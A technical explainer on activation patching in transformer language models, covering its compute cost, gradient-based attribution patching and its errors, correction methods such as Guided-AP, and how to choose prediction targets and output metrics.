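# Training a cheap network to predict activation-patching effects

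## What activation patching measures and what it costs

Activation patching is an experimental method for finding out which parts of a neural network matter for a particular behaviour. The experimenter runs the network on one input, replaces one internal value with the value it had on another input, lets the rest of the computation continue, and measures how much the output changes. The method is a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how a network's internal computations produce its outputs. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists causal tracing, interchange intervention, resample ablation and causal mediation analysis as other names for it.

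Activation patching takes a lot of compute because every value tested needs its own run of the network, and a language model has a great many values. One response is to perform real interventions on a sample of cases, then train a second model that takes less compute (the predictor) to estimate the remaining effects from an ordinary run of the network under study (the studied model).

### Activations, components and prompt pairs

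Most of this work concerns transformer language models. These models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keep a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways each layer adds to these vectors. Attention heads compute weights over the current and earlier tokens and use them to carry information from those positions to the current one. A feedforward block then processes each position separately, using thousands of neurons that each produce a single number. The model uses the last token's final vector to compute a logit for every token in the vocabulary, a raw score that is higher for tokens more likely to come next.

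An activation is any number or vector the model computes between input and output. Activations change with every prompt, while the model's weights stay fixed once training ends. A component is any part of the studied model on which an experimenter can intervene, such as an attention head, a neuron, a layer's output at one token, or a span of the input. The experimenter chooses how finely to divide the model, and that choice determines most of the compute required.

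Patching also needs two prompts. The clean prompt produces the behaviour of interest, and the contrasting prompt (many papers say "corrupted") differs from it in a chosen way. The experiment holds constant whatever the two prompts share. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the clean prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" picks out the parts of the model that deal with the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation of the Colosseum prompt picks out those that deal with the language.

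### One patch, step by step

Take the clean prompt "Paris is the capital of", which a competent model completes with "France", and the contrasting prompt "Rome is the capital of", which it completes with "Italy". The pair comes from Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. Suppose the component under test is one attention head halfway up the model, and the output score is the logit of "France" minus the logit of "Italy". With invented scores, the experiment goes like this:

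1. Run the model on "Rome is the capital of" and save the head's output at each token. The score on this run is −5, a clear preference for "Italy".
2. Run the model on "Paris is the capital of" with nothing changed. The score is 6.
3. Run the model on "Paris is the capital of" again. When the computation reaches the chosen head, discard its output and put in the one saved from the Rome run. Everything before the head stays as it was in step 2, and the model computes everything after it afresh from the altered value.
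4. Note the new score, say 1.5, and subtract the score from step 2.

The difference is −4.5. The model still answers "France", but by a much smaller margin. Replacing the embedding of "Paris", the only token that differs between the prompts, would turn the run into the Rome run and change the score by −11, so this one head accounts for about two fifths of the full change. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, routinely divide each patch's effect by the full change, which puts most results between 0 and 1. They also choose replacement words with the same number of tokens as the originals, so that the positions in the two runs line up.

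In symbols, write $x$ for the clean prompt, $x'$ for the contrasting prompt, $a_i(x')$ for component $i$'s activation on the contrasting prompt, and $F$ for the output score. The patching effect of component $i$ is

$$\Delta_i = F\big(x;\; a_i \leftarrow a_i(x')\big) - F(x),$$

that is, the score with $i$'s activation replaced minus the score without the replacement. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, use the same symbol for the same quantity. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, also start from this difference, but they average it over many prompt pairs and then drop the sign, since what they want is a component's overall importance to a behaviour.

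Zhang and Nanda patch in the opposite direction, putting clean activations into the corrupted run and looking for those that restore the correct answer. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), a study of how such models ground language, also patches in this direction. The two directions can give different results about which components matter, so anyone building a predictor has to choose which direction to use for the training target.

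Researchers also choose how to score the output. Li and colleagues' predictor predicts whether the patch changes the model's answer, and to what, rather than a numerical score. Changed answers can be rare, so to collect enough of them, they divided the studied model's layers into four blocks and patched a whole block at a time.

Ablation, a method closely related to patching, removes a component's contribution instead of replacing it with a value from a chosen contrasting prompt. It does this by setting the contribution to zero, to an average or to a random sample, or by masking attention to the component. (Some papers use "resample ablation" to mean the patch described above.) Ablating part of the input means deleting it. Li and colleagues, for example, delete a phrase such as "Hint: B" from a question and check whether the answer changes. Ablation can detect a contribution that is the same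 on both prompts, which patching would miss. A head that contributed only "the answer is a country" would have nearly the same output on the Paris and Rome prompts, so its patching effect would be close to zero, yet zeroing it might ruin the answer. Ferrando and colleagues warn that zeroing or adding noise can push the model into states that no real text would produce, where its behaviour may reveal little about how it normally works.

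### What a full sweep costs

A single patch takes about as much compute as one forward pass, meaning one run of the model from input to output. The total grows large when the patch is repeated many times. Zhang, Zheng and Wang describe the compute required for exact patching as linear in both the number of components and the number of prompts, so it scales with the product of the two.

The 8-billion-parameter model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) has 32 layers, each with 32 attention heads and 14,336 neurons. Patching each of its 1,024 heads on 1,000 prompts takes 1,024,000 patched runs, but only 2,000 unpatched runs for the baseline scores and replacement activations. Patching at a finer granularity multiplies the number of patched runs, as the following table shows for 1,000 prompts of 20 tokens each.

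| Unit patched | Components | Patched runs for 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Whole layer | 32 | 32,000 |
| Attention head, all tokens together | 1,024 | about 1 million |
| Attention head at one token | 20,480 | about 20 million |
| Neuron, all tokens together | 458,752 | about 459 million |
| Neuron at one token | 9,175,040 | about 9.2 billion |

Larger models and longer prompts have more components to patch. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion, one for each neuron at each token position, for a single 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind.

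*When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) patched the outputs of whole blocks, rather than individual heads, in Qwen3 models. This coarse sweep took between a few hours (for a 1.7-billion-parameter model) and roughly a day per model on a single data-centre GPU. Each patched run generated a full answer of up to 4,096 tokens, with a forward pass for every token.

Some of this computation is avoidable, because a patch halfway up the model leaves the lower half unchanged, yet standard tools recompute all of it. In *Cost Accounting for Reactive Computational Graphs*, Khemais (2026) calculated how much compute a system would save by recomputing only what is downstream of each patch. If every layer takes the same amount of compute, a patch at a random depth has on average half the network after it, so a full sweep takes half as much compute. The saving is larger if the layers that use the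 most compute are near the input and smaller if they are near the output. Two sweeps of transformers on GPUs came within 1.3% of the predicted ratio. Halving the compute is useful, but a million runs still take as much as half a million full runs, and the total still grows in proportion to the number of components.

Another way to reduce the computation is to patch fewer components. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied Chinchilla, which has 80 layers of 64 heads, but patched only 45 components. It selected them by direct effect, the amount a component adds straight to the output logits. One ordinary run per prompt gives the direct effects of all components, so this screen was quick, but direct effects were only loosely related to patching effects. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller patching effects,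 and one head mattered mostly through how later heads used its output, which direct effects don't include.

Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate every component's effect from two forward passes and one backward pass. According to *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025), this reduces the number of passes for $n$ prompts and $k$ components from the order of $nk$ to the order of $n$. Attribution patching is the natural alternative to a trained predictor, so any argument for training one has to address it.

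### When a predictor pays for itself

Training a predictor is a form of amortisation, which means doing a large computation once so that each later answer needs little computation. Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, traces the computational sense of the term to work on statistical inference. In one of his examples, a trained network took 0.4 milliseconds to produce solutions of the same quality as ones that took 8 seconds to compute from scratch. Covert, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Amortization*, apply the idea to explanations of machine-learning models, where the alternative to running a long computation for every input is learning to predict its result.

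The break-even point takes one line of algebra. Let $T$ be the whole cost of training, including the real interventions that supply the labels (the measured effects from which the predictor learns). Let $s$ be the cost of explaining one input by patching, and $p$ the cost of explaining it with the predictor. For $N$ inputs, patching costs $Ns$ and the predictor costs $T + Np$. The predictor is cheaper when $T + Np < Ns$, which rearranges to

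$$N > \frac{T}{s - p}.$$

The number of inputs to be explained has to exceed the training cost divided by the saving per input.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a full sweep takes 1,000 forward passes per prompt and the predictor uses as much computation as 2. Labeling 2,000 training prompts with 100 patches each takes 200,000 passes, and fitting the predictor uses the equivalent of another 100,000, so $T$ is 300,000. The predictor then saves 998 passes per prompt, which makes up for its training after about 300 prompts. For 1,000 prompts, it uses 302,000 passes including training, compared with a million for full sweeps. It uses about three times as much computation as full sweeps if there are only 100 prompts.

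The break-even point depends heavily on what the predictor replaces. If the realistic alternative is a gradient estimate plus a few dozen real patches to check the largest values, at 52 passes per prompt, the saving drops to 50 passes per prompt and the break-even point rises to 6,000 prompts.

Trained explainers for other kinds of model also move the heavy computation into a training stage, carried out once for each model studied. Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, trained a network to mark the important regions of an image in a single pass. Covert and colleagues found that this approach, known as amortisation, was generally more efficient once the training set held at least a moderate number of examples, which meant more than 1,000 in their work on the value of individual training data points.

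Zhang, Zheng and Wang used a limited number of exact patches to learn corrections to gradient estimates. Where the corrections helped, the researchers project that correcting a component's average effect would break even at 500 to 2,700 prompts. They project 1,900 to 24,000 prompts for learning which components to check by real patching.

The formula applies only where the corrections helped, because it assumes that the predictor's answers are about as good as the ones they replace. In one setting, where the model had to complete a sentence with the right one of two names, learned selection gave 29% more error than using the same total computation for extra patches. Using such a predictor on more prompts would not make it worthwhile.

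### What goes into the predictor

Papers in this area often promise explanations "in a single forward pass", meaning that the studied model runs once on the input, with no intervention, and the predictor uses what that run produces. The predictor also needs computation of its own, which is negligible for a linear formula and considerable for a language model. Predicting the effect of a patch from a particular contrasting prompt can require a second ordinary run to obtain the replacement activation, which Li and colleagues give their predictor as an input. Either way, prediction saves compute because the number of runs no longer grows with the number of components.

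Static activations are the activations and attention weights recorded in an ordinary run, without patching. They describe what the studied model did, whereas a patching effect describes what it would do if someone intervened. The difference is easiest to see when a model has redundant parts. Suppose two heads each supply "France" and either would be enough. Patching one changes little because the other still supplies it, so both have an effect near zero even though both are active in the ordinary run. Heimersheim and Nanda describe real cases that are even harder to predict, in which a backup head does not perform a task in the ordinary run and takes it over only after an experimenter disrupts the head that normally performs it. In one study they cite, the backup made up for about 70% of what was lost.

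A predictor could get such a case right by learning from its labels that this head has a backup and that its effect is therefore small. It could also have learned only that heads with strong attention to the subject tend to have large effects, which may hold across most of its training prompts and fail here. Amos points out that a fully amortised model does not use the original problem after training, so nothing would correct the error during prediction. A predictor is faithful if its outputs match what real interventions do, including interventions unlike those it was trained on. A predictor that has learned only the usual association can score as well as a faithful one on prompts that resemble the training data, and the two differ only on prompts where that association fails.

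## Checking whether gradient estimates are already good enough

A trained predictor has to be more accurate than attribution patching, which estimates every patching effect from gradients and needs no labels. For most attention heads and many neurons, the gradient estimates are within a few per cent of the measured effects, so a predictor can add little. For whole layers and a few of the most important heads, the estimates can be off by half or have the wrong sign. Comparing the estimates with a few hundred real patches should mostly show which case applies to a given model and task.

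### A straight-line estimate of every patch

Hold the clean prompt fixed and treat the output score as a function $F(a)$ of one component's activation $a$. A patch changes the activation by $\delta$, its value on the contrasting prompt minus its value on the clean one, so the patching effect is $\Delta = F(a+\delta) - F(a)$. Taylor's theorem expands the patched score as a series:

$$F(a+\delta) = F(a) + \nabla F(a)\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta + \cdots$$

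The gradient $\nabla F(a)$ holds the rate at which the score changes with each number in the activation. The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how fast the gradient itself changes (the curvature). Attribution patching drops the Hessian term and everything after it, leaving the estimate

$$g = \nabla F(a)\cdot\delta.$$

One forward pass on each prompt gives $\delta$ for every component, and one backward pass from the clean score gives every gradient. Each estimate is then a multiplication and a sum. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda calculated that patching every head at every position in GPT-2 XL on a 100-token prompt would take 120,000 forward passes, while attribution patching takes about as much compute as four forward passes.

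The attribution patching estimate is exact when the score is linear in the activation, but it can be far off when the score curves. Suppose a neuron has activation 0 on the Paris prompt and 2 on the Rome prompt, and the score is $F(a) = 6 - 0.25a - a^2$ (the numbers are invented). A real patch changes the score from 6 to 1.5, an effect of −4.5. The slope at $a = 0$ is −0.25, so attribution patching gives −0.25 × 2 = −0.5, which is nine times too small. If the slope there were +0.25, the estimate would also have the wrong sign, at +0.5 when the true effect is −3.5.

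The error also depends on the direction of the patch. If we patch the clean value back into the Rome run, the slope at $a = 2$ is −4.25 and the change is −2, so the estimated effect is +8.5, but the true effect is +4.5.

### Where the estimate goes wrong

Attention is the best-understood source of error in gradient estimates. A head computes a matching score for each earlier token and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. If only one score varies, its weight follows an S-shaped curve, flat at both ends. At a score of 6 (with the competing scores fixed so that 0 means an even split), the weight is 0.998 and the slope is about 0.0025. A patch that lowers the score to −2 cuts the weight to 0.12, but the gradient estimate, which assumes a constant slope, predicts a fall of only 0.02. Kramár and colleagues found many such underestimates for queries and keys, the vectors from which a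 head computes its matching scores.

They also found that gradient estimates miss some components because of cancellation. A component can affect the output directly and also have an opposite effect through later layers. If the direct effect is +10 and the indirect effect is −9, the total is +1. A 10% error that makes the indirect effect −9.9 reduces the estimated total to 0.1.

Gradient estimates are even less accurate for large components. Transformers repeatedly rescale the residual stream to a standard size, and a gradient taken through that step is zero along the stream's own direction. Nanda found that the estimates agreed well with actual patching for head outputs in GPT-2 Small, but poorly for the residual stream and the first feedforward block. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports median errors of 4% to 7% for attention heads and 4% to 6% for neurons patched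 after their nonlinearity. The errors were 33% to 35% for neurons patched before it, and 42% to 46% for the residual stream and the outputs of whole feedforward blocks.

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) reports the most discouraging result. McCann trained a two-layer transformer with 104,448 parameters to track nested brackets, then compared gradient estimates with the measured effect of replacing each component's activation with its average. Across five trained copies of the model, the correlations were −0.218, −0.194, −0.632, +0.110 and +0.585, so in three of the five, components with higher estimates tended to have lower measured effects. McCann's explanation is that training had driven the loss close to a minimum, where gradients are small and noisy and curvature accounts for most of the change.

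That result rests on ten components per copy and uses the training loss as its score, and training pushes the gradient of the loss towards zero. There is no similar reason to expect a small gradient for the difference between two logits. McCann's follow-up on Pythia-70m, a small public language model, found a correlation of 0.05, but it tested six whole layers, the type of component for which gradient estimates are least accurate. The finding is therefore a good reason to distrust gradient estimates of the loss in a fully trained model, but a weaker reason to distrust them for individual heads scored by logit difference.

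*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* reports another case in π0.5, a model that controls robots. The correlation between attribution patching's estimates and the real patching effects was 0.089, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Attribution patching predicted that changing direction words would have the largest positive effect of any change tested, but real patching showed a negative effect.

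### Fixes that need no training

Kramár and colleagues' improved version, AtP\*, handles attention and cancellation separately. For queries and keys, it recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only from there on. This takes less compute than two extra forward passes for all queries and keys combined. For cancellation, it repeats the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and averages the absolute estimates. Blocking a layer that carries an opposing indirect effect stops that effect from cancelling the direct one. The repeated passes matter less when averaging over many prompts, because a cancellation on one prompt rarely recurs on the next.

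Integrated gradients account for curvature by averaging the gradient along the path from the old activation to the new one. In the invented example, the slope falls steadily from −0.25 to −4.25, so its average is −2.25, and −2.25 × 2 gives the correct −4.5. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) recommends the method when the clean gradient is close to zero, because the ordinary estimate is then small even if the activation matters a lot. McCann used integrated gradients on the bracket model and obtained correlations above 0.9995.

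Those correlations were guaranteed, as McCann points out, because the integral of the gradient along the path equals the effect of the intervention. McCann's version also needs 32 gradient evaluations per component to reproduce the result of a single real ablation. The version in *Beyond Patching* (2026) moves the whole input gradually from one prompt to the other, so it needs only a handful of passes for all components. However, it measures each component's contribution while everything else is changing too, which is different from measuring the effect of one isolated patch.

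*RelP* (2025) uses the same amount of compute as attribution patching but replaces the gradients with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, a set of rules for distributing the output score backwards through the layers.

Zhang and Wang's second-order correction puts back the Hessian term that attribution patching drops:

$$\hat\Delta = g + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta.$$

The full Hessian $H$ is far too large to store, but differentiating $\nabla F(a)\cdot\delta$ once more gives the product $H\delta$ directly. In the example, the second derivative is −2, so the correction is ½ × (−2) × 2² = −4, which changes the estimate from −0.5 to the true value of −4.5. A real network also has higher-order terms, and the correction can overshoot for large patches, so Zhang and Wang also divide the patch into several smaller steps and correct each one.

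They tested both versions on attention heads. They averaged the error over the five heads with the largest measured effects and expressed it as a share of the full range of effects. In indirect-object identification (IOI), a model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
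|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual completion | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual completion | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

The correction works well on IOI, apart from the overshoot in Pythia-410M, but barely helps on factual completion, where curvature may not be the main problem. On that task in Gemma-2-2B, ten-step integrated gradients left an error of 40.6% and the five-step correction left 40.7%. Both methods should approach the true effect as the steps get smaller, so it is odd that their errors are still this large and nearly equal.

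The correction also saves compute only if one Hessian product serves many components, because each product takes a forward pass and two backward passes, equivalent to about five forward passes, whereas a real patch takes one. But a joint product includes interactions between components, which isolated patches exclude. In a later paper, the same two researchers and Minxing Zheng (Zhang et al.) measured those interactions in Qwen3-8B. At the median, the interactions' combined curvature was 5.8 times a head's own curvature among 32 heads, and 77 times among all 1,152.

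In their timings on Gemma-2-9B neurons, correcting 256 selected neurons with separate Hessian products took about 19 seconds per layer. Actually patching the neurons with the largest estimates took 1.3 to 2.6 seconds and left less error. Eight-point integrated gradients on 256 neurons took about 147 seconds, longer than patching all 14,336 neurons in the layer.

The Hessian term is still useful as a warning. Zhang and Wang divide it by the first-order estimate to get a reliability score, $|\delta^\top H\delta| / (2|g|)$, which is 8 in the invented example. On Pythia-410M, a cut-off of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. It also flagged many better estimates: 40% of all components were flagged, and only about a third of those were off by more than half. One head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by measured effect but 27th by attribution patching. Its score was 1.32, so the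 check would have flagged it.

### Guided-AP: learning the error instead of the effect

Guided-AP, which Zhang and colleagues published in October 2026, is about the smallest learned predictor possible. It keeps the gradient estimate and learns only what that estimate gets wrong. Write $e_i = \Delta_i - g_i$ for the error on component $i$. With a budget of $B$ real patches per prompt, the method chooses a set $S$ of $B$ components to measure and estimates the rest:

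$$\hat\Delta_i = \begin{cases}\Delta_i & \text{if } i \text{ is in } S,\\ g_i + c_i & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The result then depends on the choice of $S$ and the corrections $c_i$. Zhang and colleagues choose them one way for a single prompt and another way for many prompts of the same task.

Within one prompt, the method uses one correction for all unmeasured components. It sorts a layer's neurons into eight equal groups by the size of their gradient estimates and patches eight neurons from each group, for a pilot sample of 64. The correction is the median error in this sample. With a 256-patch budget, the method uses the remaining 192 patches on the neurons with the largest estimates.

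Correcting the estimates by the median error works better than using the mean because a few errors are huge. If five pilot errors are 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 and 5.0, the median is 0.3 and the mean is 1.24. Adding 0.3 to each estimate brings four of the five within 0.1 of the true value, while adding 1.24 makes those four worse. In the experiments, the median worked better than the mean in all nine combinations of model and task.

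Each pilot patch is one fewer patch for the largest estimates, so the pilot has to earn its place. Theorem 1 in the paper compares Guided-AP with spending the whole budget on verification, meaning real patches of the components with the largest estimates. For $N$ components, the difference in mean absolute error (MAE) is

$$N\,(\mathrm{MAE}_{\text{verify}} - \mathrm{MAE}_{\text{guided}}) = H_U - E_U - C.$$

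Here $H_U$ is the error that the best possible shift would remove from the unmeasured components, $E_U$ is the error added by using the pilot median instead of that shift, and $C$ is the error that the displaced verifications would have removed. The method does better than those verifications when the errors mostly have the same sign and similar sizes. With a pilot of $n$ patches, the chance that the pilot median falls outside the range between the $\tfrac12 - t$ and $\tfrac12 + t$ quantiles of the error distribution is at most $2e^{-2nt^2}$. For 64 patches and $t = 0.2$, that is about 1%, so the pilot median almost always lies between the 30th and 70th percentiles.

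On Gemma-2-9B, Guided-AP had 17% lower error than verification alone on IOI, 26% lower on factual completion and 20% lower on subject–verb agreement, at equal running time. Rescoring these estimates against a higher-precision reference shrank the error reductions to between 10% and 23%. The pilot median gave 96% to 97% of the benefit of the best shift. Error fell by 11% to 24% on Qwen3-14B and by 14% to 18% on Qwen3-32B, where 256 patches cover only 1% of a layer's neurons.

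The pilot has to be representative. Applying the median error from the 256 neurons with the largest estimates to the other neurons increased the error in eight of nine settings and nearly doubled it on Gemma IOI.

These are percentages of an already small error, however. In a 30-prompt comparison on Gemma, the plain gradient estimates were off by 1.4% to 1.8% of the total effect, and Guided-AP reduced that to between 0.7% and 1.2%. Both Guided-AP and verification alone found nearly all of the ten most important neurons. The correction therefore doesn't help a researcher who only wants a list of important neurons, but it may help a lot when the error must be below 1%. On IOI, Guided-AP reached that target in 2.1 seconds per layer, while verification alone took 16.4. On subject–verb agreement, verification alone was faster, at 0.4 seconds against 1.3, and on factual completion Guided-AP missed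 the target.

When used across many prompts, the method learns about each component separately. Zhang and colleagues made 1,600 real patches on 50 calibration prompts and tested the method on 100 others, this time with attention heads in Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The calibration errors have two uses, which require different information.

To choose which heads to verify with real patching, you need only the size of the error. Suppose one head's estimates have errors of +2, −2, +2 and −2 on four prompts, and another's are always 1 too low. The first head's average error is zero, so no constant correction would help, yet every estimate is off by 2. That head should be patched first. The second head needs no patching because adding 1 to each estimate fixes it, but this correction requires predicting the sign of the error as well as its size.

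Guided-AP therefore fits a separate model of error size, in which the log of the error is linear in the log of the gradient estimate, with an adjustment for each head. By Proposition 1, if every predicted size is within $\epsilon$ of the expected remaining error, choosing the top $B$ heads by prediction adds at most $2B\epsilon$ to the total expected error.

Lemma 2 shows that a correction to a head's average effect helps if and only if it has the same sign as the average error and is less than twice its size. If the average error is 1, a correction of 1.5 helps, while 2.5 or −0.1 does harm.

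Theorem 2 covers corrections on individual prompts. Let $R(c)$ be a component's expected absolute error after a correction $c$, and $\Gamma$ the improvement from the best constant correction. If $\hat c$ is the median of $n$ labels drawn at random, then with probability at least $1 - 2e^{-2nt^2}$

$$R(\hat c) \le R(0) - \Gamma + 2t\,w(t),$$

where $w(t)$ is the width of the error distribution between the quantiles $\tfrac12 - t$ and $\tfrac12 + t$. A consistent bias makes $\Gamma$ large and a narrow spread makes the last term small. The guarantee lapses if the labels are not a random sample.

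The best results came from correcting estimates of average effects. Guided-AP adds each head's mean calibration error to its average gradient estimate and makes no real patches on the new prompts. On factual completion, this cut the error by 75% in Qwen3-8B and 79% in Qwen2.5-7B. Using the same 1,600 calibration measurements directly as estimates of the average effects was 5.8 to 14.9 times worse than using them to correct the gradients, and worse than leaving the gradients uncorrected. A head's effect varies from prompt to prompt, and the gradient captures much of that variation without any patching, so the limited measurements are more useful for estimating only what the gradient misses.

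Results on the other tasks were mixed. On subject–verb agreement, the error fell by about a fifth in one model and a quarter in the other, but neither improvement was statistically significant. On IOI in Qwen2.5-7B, the correction made the averages 52% worse. The calibration patches had gone to the heads with the largest gradient estimates on each prompt, so each head's errors were measured on prompts where its estimate was unusually large. Zhang and colleagues consider the failure consistent with that bias. Spreading each head's patches evenly over prompts would avoid the bias, but would use more patches on heads that hardly matter.

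Learned verification was less successful. With 16 real patches per prompt and a projected 10,000 prompts, its error was 12% lower than that of ordinary verification on IOI in Qwen3-8B, but 18% to 20% higher on factual completion in both models. For an analysis of 100 prompts, ordinary verification beat both learned verification and the corrected averages in every comparison.

### When to stop and when to train something larger

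A short check compares the gradient estimates with measured patching effects for a random sample of components spread over the whole range of estimates. The sample has to include components with small estimates, because an important component can go unnoticed among them. Kramár and colleagues also test for such misses by patching random groups of the lower-ranked components and comparing the average effect of the groups that contain a given component with that of the groups that don't. This puts a statistical upper limit on the largest effect the ranking has missed, without a separate patch for each component.

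If the errors are small enough for the purpose, there is no need to train a network. On Gemma-2-9B neurons, plain attribution patching met a 2% error target on all three tasks without any verification. If the purpose is to find the few components that matter most, it is enough to patch the top-ranked ones directly. Whole layers are usually few enough to patch directly, and Kramár and colleagues suggest doing so unless long prompts multiply the number of patches.

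If the errors are too large, their pattern can guide the choice of model. Errors that mostly share a sign within a prompt need only a median shift, which is worthwhile from the first prompt. If errors recur in the same components, they need one correction per component, provided the analysis covers thousands of prompts and the labels are a representative sample.

A larger predictor makes sense when the errors in the gradient estimates are large and change with the prompt, so a constant can't correct them. It also makes sense when the outcome of interest, such as which answer the model would switch to after a patch, has no useful gradient. Where gradients are available, the predictor should have to beat Guided-AP's constants on the same number of real patches.

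## Choosing which effect to predict and how to score the prediction

A predictor learns to reproduce its labels, including any errors introduced by the labeling procedure. Testing on held-out labels won't reveal these errors if the same procedure produced the held-out labels. The choice of target therefore comes before data collection.

### Five possible targets

In the invented Paris example, patching one head from the Rome prompt lowered the score from 6 to 1.5, but the answer stayed "France". The table shows what a predictor could learn from experiments on that head.

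| Target | Possible label | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of one patch | −4.5 | What happens when other components change too |
| Effect of ablating a random set | −7 for this head and 15 others | How much each member of the set contributed |
| Whether the answer changes | No | The size of the effect |
| The new answer | "France" | How close the model came to switching |
| How much can go without harm | Keep 60% of the head | How much harm full removal would do |

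The effect of a single patch is the natural thing to predict when the network will replace a sweep of single patches. These predictions can mislead anyone who wants to change several components at once, because two redundant heads each have an effect near zero even though patching both would stop the model from producing the answer.

Random sets reveal that kind of redundancy. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) trained a predictor called AT2 to score parts of the input, such as words or sentences. They hid each part from the model with probability one half and recorded the probability of the model's original response. The scores of the parts left in should add up to a number that rises and falls with that probability. A part's score therefore reflects its average effect when about half of the others are hidden. However, half-hidden text is unlike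 most real prompts, and this average may not match the effect of removing one sentence from the full text.

AT2's training loss also does not depend on the scale of the predictions. The loss falls as the Pearson correlation between predicted and measured outcomes rises, and multiplying every prediction by ten leaves that correlation unchanged.

Li and colleagues chose the third and fourth targets. A yes-or-no label loses a lot of information. Patching the head in the example removed three quarters of the model's margin but still gets a "no", while a patch that moves the score from 0.2 to −0.1 gets a "yes". Heimersheim and Nanda advise against such thresholds when exploring a model, because many components usually contribute and the one that happens to flip the answer gets all the credit. They consider a yes-or-no score reasonable for confirming a hypothesis about a whole circuit (a set of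 components that together perform a task).

The new answer gives information about the patch's effect that a single number can't. A switch to "Italy" suggests that the patch carried over information about the country, whereas a switch to "the" suggests that it damaged the computation. The logit difference between "France" and "Italy" could be similar in both cases.

The last target is how much of each component an experimenter can remove while the output stays nearly the same. The predictor returns a mask, a number between 0 and 1 for each component, and its training loss compares the masked model's output with the original. This is similar to circuit discovery, where researchers look for a small set of connections that is sufficient for a task. More than one mask may work. If two heads are redundant, the mask can remove either one and keep the other, so a mask value of 0 doesn't mean that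 a head had no effect.

### What replaces the activation

After choosing the target, the experimenter still has to choose what replaces the original activation. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement can harm the output. It deletes information about the prompt, and it can also insert false information, which they call spoofing. Replacing an activation from the Paris prompt with one from the Rome prompt does both.

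Spoofing is what an experimenter wants to measure when the question is whether the head carries the country's identity. It is a source of error when the question is how much the model loses without the head. To reduce it, Li and Janson replace the activation with the constant that does the least damage on average over the task:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\, L\big(M(x;\, a_i \leftarrow a),\; M(x)\big).$$

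Here $M(x)$ is the model's ordinary output, $M(x; a_i \leftarrow a)$ is its output with component $i$ set to $a$, and $L$ measures the difference between them. Gradient descent finds the constant $a^*$, starting from the component's mean activation. Any replacement that doesn't depend on the prompt deletes the same information, so Li and Janson attribute any damage beyond what $a^*$ causes to spoofing.

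They measured attention heads and feedforward blocks in GPT-2 small on IOI, the name-completion task. For the median component, replacing the output with the optimal constant did 11.1% as much damage as replacing it with zero, 17.7% as much as using a random sample, and 33.0% as much as using the mean. By this account, nearly nine tenths of the typical zeroing effect came from using zero as the replacement value.

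The choice also changes the ranking. Zeroing had a rank correlation of 0.59 with patching from a contrasting prompt, compared with about 0.83 for the mean or a random sample and 0.91 for the optimal constant. A predictor trained on zeroing would therefore predict patching effects poorly, even if it reproduced its training labels perfectly. The optimal constant has to be optimised separately for each component, but the same value then works for every prompt in the task.

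Patching from another prompt requires choosing how to make that prompt. Zhang and Nanda compared swapping a key word for a similar one with adding random noise to the word's embedding. In a test of factual recall in GPT-2 XL, the largest effects were two to five times as high with noise as with word swaps. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the heads that copy the correct name normally gave it an average attention weight of 0.58. After a word swap they still attended mainly to one name, but after noise they split their attention between the two, at 0.26 and 0.21. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the mechanism itself as well as removing the information, and they recommend word swaps where possible.

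### The output score and the size of the component

The same change in logit difference can produce a large or small change in probability, depending on the starting point. If a model is choosing between two answers, raising the logit difference from −1 to 1 raises the probability of the first answer from 27% to 73%, while raising it from 5 to 7 raises the probability from 99.3% to 99.9%. A network trained to predict changes in probability would have to learn two very different labels, even though the component changed the logit difference by the same amount in both cases.

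Measuring effects by probability can also miss components that hurt the correct answer. In Zhang and Nanda's IOI experiment, the probability of the original name was only 0.03 before they patched in clean activations, so patching a head could lower it by at most 0.03. One of the two known harmful heads went undetected. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the starting probability fell to 0.0005 and both heads went undetected. They could still detect both heads using logit difference.

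*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) shows the same problem with accuracy. GPT-2 small got 0% of a set of addition questions right, so no ablation could lower its accuracy. It scored 99.5% on a word-copying task, and at that level an ablation can make the model much less confident without changing its answers. The log-probability of the correct answer could still change in both cases.

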